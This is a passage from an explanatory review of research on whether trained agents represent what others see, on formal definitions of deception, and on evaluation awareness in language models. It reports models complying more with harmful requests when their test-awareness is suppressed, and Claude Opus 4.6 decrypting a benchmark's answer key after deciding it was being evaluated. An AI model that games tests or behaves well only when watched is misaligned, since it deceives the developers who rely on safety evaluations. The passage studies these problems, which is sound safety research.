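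The results for a second model, DeepSeek-7B, are weaker. Its false-belief accuracy rose from 47% to 74%, but it got both versions right in only 38% of cases, compared with 37% before. The change mostly made it more likely to answer that the character was mistaken. The direction also transferred only partly to other questions. When Mistral-7B had to predict what the character would do, the direction found with belief questions raised its accuracy on false-belief stories from 30% to 40%.

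The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that these representations become more reliable in larger models and in models trained to follow instructions. But the representation of another person's belief changes with irrelevant details of the prompt, while the representation of the facts is fairly stable.

In a more demanding kind of intervention, researchers predict an answer that neither story would give on its own. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues did this in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025). In their stories, two characters each fill a container with a drink, and the model has to say what one of them believes a container holds. The researchers suspected that the model first retrieves a pointer, which records whether the right drink came first or second in the story, and then uses it to look up the drink.

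In one experiment, the original story's answer was coffee and a second story's answer was tea. The researchers copied the model's activity from the second story into the original. When they copied it at a late layer, the model answered "tea", because the drink itself had already been retrieved. When they copied it at a middle layer, the model answered "beer", the other drink in the original story. A pointer explains this, since the copied activity meant "the drink that came first", which was beer in the original story. The researchers ran 80 cases of each experiment, using only stories that the model had answered correctly.

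When the text stated that one character could watch the other, the language model also formed what Prakash and colleagues call a visibility ID. This ID encodes who is observing whom, and the model uses it to retrieve what the observed character did and update the observer's beliefs. The trained vision module in Standoff failed at a similar step, but the language model's task was easier because the text stated who could see whom.

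A July 2026 follow-up makes the earlier belief results harder to interpret. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, studied sentences such as "Anna believes the cup is blue; in reality it is red." They found a part of the model's activity that controlled its answer about Anna's belief, but changing that part altered its answers about the real colour just as strongly. The part stored a colour but not whether the colour was believed or real. The model made that distinction elsewhere, when it read the question, using a mechanism the researchers call a router.

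A researcher who had tested only questions about belief could have mistaken the colour store for a representation of belief. The same mistake is possible with a food competition agent. A state that controls whether the agent takes the food might represent the food's location, in which case changing that state would disrupt the choice whether or not a rival was watching.

Steele and colleagues also warn that a search for an effective intervention may find one that works through a mechanism the network doesn't normally use. To guard against this, they limited the search to simple linear changes, compared the results with those of random changes, and removed the routers to check that the model normally relied on them. In *Beliefs in feedback* (2026), partly replacing a network's representation of one agent's belief moved its predictions only part of the way. An intervention that simply broke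 the network would be unlikely to produce this graded effect.

### Which tests have food competition agents taken?

In published work on food competition agents, researchers have used only one of the four tests, linear probing, in close to its full form. The Tartu group's probes succeeded on most of its networks, but because the room had no barriers, they could not distinguish seeing from facing.

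The Standoff experiments tested networks on new cases that changed what the opponent had seen but kept the same opaque wall, so they tested generalisation across beliefs, not across cues. No study appears to have given a food competition agent a goggles test. The closest is the modular study's attempt to train the opponent's modules on the player's own experience.

That study also replaced modules' outputs with random ones, a crude form of intervention, but the researchers had divided the agent into those modules by hand.

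### When does a cue rule become a representation of seeing?

If an agent passed all four tests, a critic could still say that it follows a very broad rule about visibility cues. A defender of the agent could reply that a rule broad enough to cover walls, doors, turned backs and tinted screens is a representation of seeing, because such a representation has nothing more to do. Aru and colleagues come close to this position when they call shortcuts one valid way that people and animals solve these tasks. They also point to a distinction in psychology between a fast, inflexible system for understanding others and a slower, flexible one. A cue rule might belong to the fast system.

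The defender's reply is persuasive only if the network implements the rule as a single mechanism. A long list of separate rules could produce the same choices in every case a researcher had thought to test. Interventions on the network can help distinguish the two. Suppose a researcher finds an internal state that controls choices in trials with walls. If changing that state has the same effect in trials with turned backs, both cues feed into a shared state. This would be evidence of Whiten's intervening variable, which behaviour alone can only suggest.

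Steele and colleagues ran this kind of check on two ways a model can learn a character's belief. A story can state what Anna believes, or it can say what she saw and leave the model to infer her belief. Changing who she saw altered the inferred belief in 99% of cases and hardly affected the stated one, so the two depended on different information. Yet in models that had not been trained to follow instructions, the part of the activity that controlled one kind of belief also controlled the other, with 74% to 97% of its usual effect. This shared state also held facts about reality, so a perspective representation must be both shared and specific to what the other individual sees or believes.

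Steele and colleagues cite the philosophers Herrmann and Levinstein, who set four standards for calling an internal state a belief, namely accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. These standards can be adapted to a state that represents what a rival sees. The state should usually match what the rival sees, and it should not imply that the rival both sees and doesn't see the same banana. It should work the same way across different rooms and barriers, and the network should use it to choose. Steele and colleagues take no position on whether their models meet these standards.

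A further experiment could test whether the network has learned a broad rule about food or a state with wider uses. The agent would first watch others in rooms without food, where they bump into obstacles when the lights are off and walk around them when the lights are on. It would then compete for food in the dark for the first time. An agent using a rule about clear lines between the rival and the food would still treat the food as watched. An agent that had learned from the collisions that darkness stops others from seeing should take the food, even though it had never been rewarded for doing so in the dark.

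If an agent did this, and the same internal state guided its choices with both rivals and partners, we would expect the same behaviour whether we called that state a visibility cue or a perspective representation. The critic could still deny that the agent understands how things look to others, and answering that objection would require a test like Lurz's with the lens.

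## What do these experiments show about deception in trained systems?

The feeding agents learned to exploit what a rival had not seen, but none deceived it, because nothing they did could change what the rival believed. The experiments show that reward alone can make an agent's behaviour depend on whether another agent is watching. Some language models also behave differently when they recognise a test, but it is less clear what those models represent.

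Exploiting ignorance, causing a false belief, and causing one on purpose are easy to confuse. Suppose a boy wants the last biscuit in the tin. If he eats it while his sister is out, he exploits her ignorance. If he then closes the tin out of habit and she assumes a biscuit is left, he has caused a false belief without meaning to. If he closes it so that she will assume this, he has deceived her in the ordinary sense.

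### Two definitions of deception

Under a functional definition, an agent deceives another if its behaviour leads the other to act as though something false were true, and if it behaves this way because doing so has brought rewards. For example, a plover that drags its wing as if it were broken can lead a fox away from its nest. This counts as deception if plovers do it because ancestors that did it lost fewer chicks, whether or not the bird intends to mislead.

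Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, use an intentional definition that Ward had developed with three other researchers. One agent deceives another about a claim if it meets three conditions:

1. It intentionally causes the other agent's decision.
2. The other agent falsely believes the claim.
3. It does not believe the claim itself.

Belief and intention have behavioural definitions here. An agent believes a claim if it acts as though it had observed the claim to be true, and would have acted differently if it had observed the claim to be false. Roughly, it intends an outcome if it would be willing to switch to another policy once that outcome was guaranteed anyway.

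In one example, a signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise. It either defends or retreats. A target sees only this move, then decides whether to attack, and it wants to attack only a weak signaller. The signaller earns 2 points for avoiding an attack and 1 point for making the move that suits it, which is defending if it is strong and retreating if it is weak. Since most signallers are strong, the target does best to attack only those that retreat.

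| Weak signaller's move | Target's response | Points for avoiding attack | Points for the suitable move | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defend | Holds back | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Retreat | Attacks | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The weak signaller therefore defends, and the target holds back as if it had observed that the signaller was strong. If the target were never going to attack, the weak signaller would earn 3 by retreating and 2 by defending, so it would retreat. It defends to prevent the attack, which makes this intentional deception.

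Sahbane and colleagues trained a signaller by simple trial and error, and it learned this deceptive policy. The policy specifies only a move for a strong signaller and one for a weak signaller, so it cannot contain a model of the target's mind. An agent can therefore meet this intentional definition without representing anyone's beliefs.

### Did the feeding agents deceive their rivals?

The Tartu agent meets neither definition. Its dominant never made a decision, so the agent had nothing to influence.

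Standoff comes closer to deception. A misinformed opponent goes to a box as though it had seen the large treat there, so by the behavioural definition it holds a false belief, which a player that tracks the treats does not share. The player benefits from the opponent's mistake, but the swap caused it. The curtains hide the player, and its move has no effect on where the opponent goes.

An experimenter could give an agent the chance to deceive by using a dominant that follows the subordinate, as many of the dominant chimpanzees did in 2001. Suppose the subordinate walks to an empty barrier, waits for the dominant to arrive and doubles back to the food. This is functional deception if training reinforced the detour because the dominant went the wrong way. The experimenter could then test for intention by locking the dominant's door. An agent that went straight to the food would have been making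 the detour to draw its rival away, while one that still made the detour would be following a habit. Even an agent that passed this test might have learned only to make detours when a rival can follow.

### What follows from the feeding experiments

The Tartu agent learned from reward to eat when the dominant could not see the food. It could have done this just by comparing positions on a grid. So if a trained system behaves differently when watched, that doesn't prove it understands what a watcher sees, and a system without this understanding may still behave differently when unwatched.

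The simulator penalized the agent for eating in view of the dominant, so its reward depended on whether it was seen. The experiment doesn't show that an agent would avoid eating in view if the reward were the same with and without a watcher.

These experiments also provide little evidence about language models, which are far larger and learn from human writing. That writing includes many accounts of exams, spies and affairs, so a language model may have learned a good deal about watchers before it is trained with rewards. The narrow rules that small networks learned in Standoff are no evidence that a language model would learn equally narrow ones, and the Tartu agent's success is no evidence that a language model will learn to hide things. Answering these questions requires experiments on language models.

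### Do language models behave differently in tests?

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It could mislead developers who use safety tests to predict how a model will behave with ordinary users. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) recall that one outside evaluator declined to assess whether a new model was misaligned because the model mentioned being tested so often. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports that Claude Sonnet 5 does this significantly more than its predecessors.

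In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) measured how framing changes a small reasoning model's behaviour. They gave it 2,587 pairs of prompts, and each pair presented the same task once as real and once as hypothetical. The model refused outright 16.5% of the time when the task was presented as real and 10.7% when it was presented as hypothetical. Most of its answers were neither clear refusals nor clear compliance.

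The researchers also put 200 harmful requests to 35 models whose weights anyone can download. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the plain requests. Compliance fell to 13.2% when the researchers added that a grader would assess the response, and to 12.2% when they instead added that the situation was real. A model that behaves well only for evaluators should have complied more often when told the situation was real. These models may have been responding to any hint that their answer mattered.

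Many reasoning models write out their thoughts before answering, so researchers can also check whether remarks about being tested affect the answer. Heidari and colleagues describe the findings as mixed. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff found that such remarks had little effect in open reasoning models, while Aranguri and Bloom found that the remarks increased refusals in the model Kimi K2.5. Schoen and colleagues found that reasoning about being tested made models take fewer covert actions.

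Reinforcement learning seems to make these remarks more common, at least in one family of models. The developers of OLMo 3 published copies of it from several stages of training. In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) found that the 32-billion-parameter version mentioned tests about equally often after the two earlier stages they examined, and much more often after reinforcement learning. Heidari and colleagues found a smaller rise at the same stage, from 3.8% to 6.1% of answers showing some sign of evaluation awareness. Feng and colleagues suggest that models may learn to anticipate what evaluators reward. That would be more complex than what the Tartu agent learned, and neither study shows that it happened.

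### What happens when researchers alter the signal

Several teams have changed a model's internal representation of being tested and observed how it behaved. In a talk, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn describes an experiment in which Anthropic suppressed features inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 associated with fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned tests less and misbehaved more.

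Anthropic found a modest effect of the same kind in Claude Opus 4.6, according to a passage that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*. The model cooperated more with misuse and with harmful instructions from the operator, while other measures changed little. Besides a worrying explanation, Anthropic offers an innocent one: considering whether a request is a test may be part of how the model detects misuse, in which case it would do the same with a real criminal's request.

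Feng and colleagues also tested whether the altered components control refusal directly. In QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, they compared each unit's activity during sentences that mentioned a test with its activity during the rest of the model's reasoning, and ranked the units by the difference. They then held the top-ranked units at the activity level typical of sentences that didn't mention a test.

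Across QwQ-32B and the OLMo models, holding 5,000 units steady reduced the share of responses that mentioned being tested from between 12.6% and 51.8%, depending on the model and benchmark, to 1.4% or less. Holding the same number of randomly chosen units steady had little effect.

QwQ-32B also refused fewer harmful requests, even in cases where it had never mentioned a test. On a fixed set of these cases, holding 30,000 units steady lowered refusals from 56.5% to 46.4%, while holding random units steady lowered them only to 54.5%. A loss of remarks about tests can't explain this drop, because the model had made none in these cases.

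The researchers then repeated the intervention without disturbing the direction in the model's activity that is associated with refusal. If Δ is the change that the intervention makes and r is the refusal direction, with length 1, the change they kept is

Δ − (Δ · r) r

For example, if Δ is (3, 4) and r is (1, 0), the model receives only (0, 4). The model still hardly mentioned tests, but it recovered about half of the lost refusals. Comparing the two versions gave a rough breakdown of the original drop in refusals.

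| Source of the drop in refusals | Share |
|---|---|
| Removing remarks about tests | 4–10%, possibly zero |
| Changing the refusal direction directly | 48–57% |
| Unspoken awareness and other internal changes | 39–47% |

The last row is only an upper limit for unspoken awareness, because the method can't separate that awareness from other changes. About half of the effect came from units that carry both "this is a test" and "refuse". Feng and colleagues point out that earlier steering experiments could have had the same overlap, so a rise in misbehaviour doesn't by itself show that a model behaves well because it thinks it is being tested.

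The effect can also be the opposite of what one would expect. Harmful requests succeeded more often when Nayan and colleagues pushed the activity of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct towards "evaluation", and less often when they pushed it towards "deployment" (ordinary use). The shifts were about 7.5 percentage points on 200 requests, and random changes to the model's activity did not produce them.

One possible reason is that models distinguish between kinds of test. In *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal*, Qwen3-32B complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning treated the prompt as a test of its abilities, such as following instructions, than when it treated the prompt as a test of its limits. A model that assumes every test measures obedience would become less safe as it became more aware of being tested. This could explain the Llama result, although nobody has checked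 it on that model.

### Surface marks or being tested?

Test questions usually look different from what ordinary users type. They may offer four lettered options or pose a tidy arithmetic problem. A model could respond to that format without representing that anyone is evaluating it, just as the Tartu agent could respond to the dominant's direction without representing what the dominant saw.

Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, separated the two in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. She trained one linear probe in the standard way, on benchmark questions and casual user prompts, and a second probe on test items and user prompts that each came in both formats. The table shows how often each probe classified a prompt as a test.

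| Kind of prompt | Standard probe | Probe trained on both formats |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Test items in conversational form | 0% | 100% |
| Casual user prompts | 0% | 0% |
| User prompts rewritten as benchmark questions | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe had learned the format. All the user prompts came from one collection of conversations and all the test items came from others, so the second probe may have learned which topics and phrasings belong to which collection. That would explain its success more simply than Devbunova's interpretation, which is that the model also carries a signal about context. The second probe also classified none of the prompts from two well-known safety benchmarks as tests, though those prompts are meant for testing models.

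Nayan and colleagues used the same design to ask models directly whether a prompt came from a test. They scored answers by AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random test prompt above a random ordinary one, so guessing scores 0.5. On ordinary transcripts, the best of 37 open models scored 0.714 and people scored 0.819. When the format no longer revealed which prompts were tests, the best model scored 0.622.

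Probes of the models' internal activity were less affected by rewording than the models' answers were. The team reworded questions from another dataset until the accuracy of one model, Gemma2-9B, fell from 57.5% to 33.8%. A probe trained on the original wording still scored at least 0.98, so the model had kept information that its answers no longer reflected. But rewording doesn't change the subject of a question, so this probe too may have been detecting subject matter.

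A model's internal representations also seem to be a poor guide to what it writes. Heidari and colleagues found an internal signal that distinguished test prompts from ordinary ones in all six models they studied, with AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. Among 1,000 test prompts, however, the strength of that signal barely predicted which answers showed awareness. The correlation never exceeded 0.19, and for four of the models it was no better than for a random direction.

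The figures for how often models show awareness of being tested are less reliable, because they depend heavily on the scoring instructions. When another language model judged the answers on a cautious scale from 0 to 3, it gave a score of 0 to at least 93.9% of each model's answers. On a scale from 0 to 100, it gave positive scores to well over half of the answers from the later OLMo models. The weak correlation appeared on both scales, but these figures don't establish that models rarely mention tests.

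The best sign that a model can respond to more than a test's format is an incident that Heidari and colleagues cite. While working through 1,266 difficult search problems, Claude Opus 4.6 twice gave up on ordinary searching, concluded that it was in an evaluation, identified which one and decrypted the answer key. Distinctive wording may have prompted that conclusion, but the model then acted on it by looking for an answer key, which would exist only if the problem was a test. That is more than a fixed response to a layout. These two cases show that one model can do this, but we don't know from them how often models behave well on safety tests because they have concluded that they are being tested.

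### Can models work out what someone else sees?

In *Visuospatial Perspective Taking in Multimodal Language Models*, Prunty, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how well four OpenAI models that accept both images and text judge what a person can see. This is a different skill from recognising a test.

The Rotating Figure Task shows the model a room from above, with a person in it and symbols such as a 6 on the floor. Level 1 questions ask whether the person can see the symbol. One model, o4-mini, got at least 98% of these right when the person faced nearly the same way as the viewer or nearly the opposite way, and 81–83% at angles in between. The hardest Level 2 questions ask which symbol the person sees on their left or right, and a 6 may look like a 9 from the person's position.

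In the Director Task, a director stands behind a shelf and asks for an object. The backs of some compartments are closed, so the director can't see inside them. If he asks for the leftmost star, the model has to ignore any star that only it can see. The table gives estimated accuracy on both tasks.

| Model | Level 2, similar views | Level 2, opposite views | Director, no hidden match | Director, hidden match |
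|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 75% | 2% | 10% | 8% |
| GPT-4o | 75% | 2% | 45% | 13% |
| o4-mini | 80% | 28% | 66% | 17% |
| o3 | 77% | 31% | 97% | 37% |

On simpler Level 2 questions, o4-mini and o3 did better when the person's view was the same as theirs or opposite to it than when the person stood at an angle in between. Prunty and colleagues attribute this to a shortcut, such as swapping left and right when the person faces the viewer, which fails at the angles in between. The Director Task is closer to the food competition test, because success depends on knowing that a barrier hides something from someone else. The models were more accurate when the shelf was described in text, so reading the image was part of the difficulty. But differences between the model's view and the director's caused a similar pattern of errors in both versions.

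OpenAI has since replaced all four models, and the study includes nothing newer than o3, so its scores shouldn't be taken as a limit on what current systems can do.

### Is concealment less worrying when it follows a cue?

A model could learn to refuse dangerous requests only when they look like benchmark questions, without having a concept of an evaluator or a plan to mislead one.

A rule like this is less worrying because it breaks easily. The networks in Standoff made errors when they met rivals whose beliefs were unlike those in training. An evaluator may therefore see at once how the model treats ordinary users by wording the same requests as those users would. But a model that represented being evaluated might also recognise the reworded test and adjust to forms of monitoring it had never met in training.

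But the rule also fails outside the laboratory, where failure is harmful. Ordinary users don't write in benchmark format, so the model would stop refusing in the situations the test was meant to predict. Its written reasoning might not reveal this, since the model follows the rule without reasoning about a test. Heidari and colleagues cite a study by Deckenbach and others in which models trained on documents about how evaluations work scored as safer without mentioning that they were being tested.

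Concealment that depends on a cue is easier to expose, but only if evaluators vary the cue. Otherwise, the test score misleads them as badly as a deliberate lie would. Such concealment could even count as deception in the functional sense. If developers keep the model versions that do well in tests, and those versions do well because they respond to the test format, the behaviour persists because it led the developers to act as though the model were safe.
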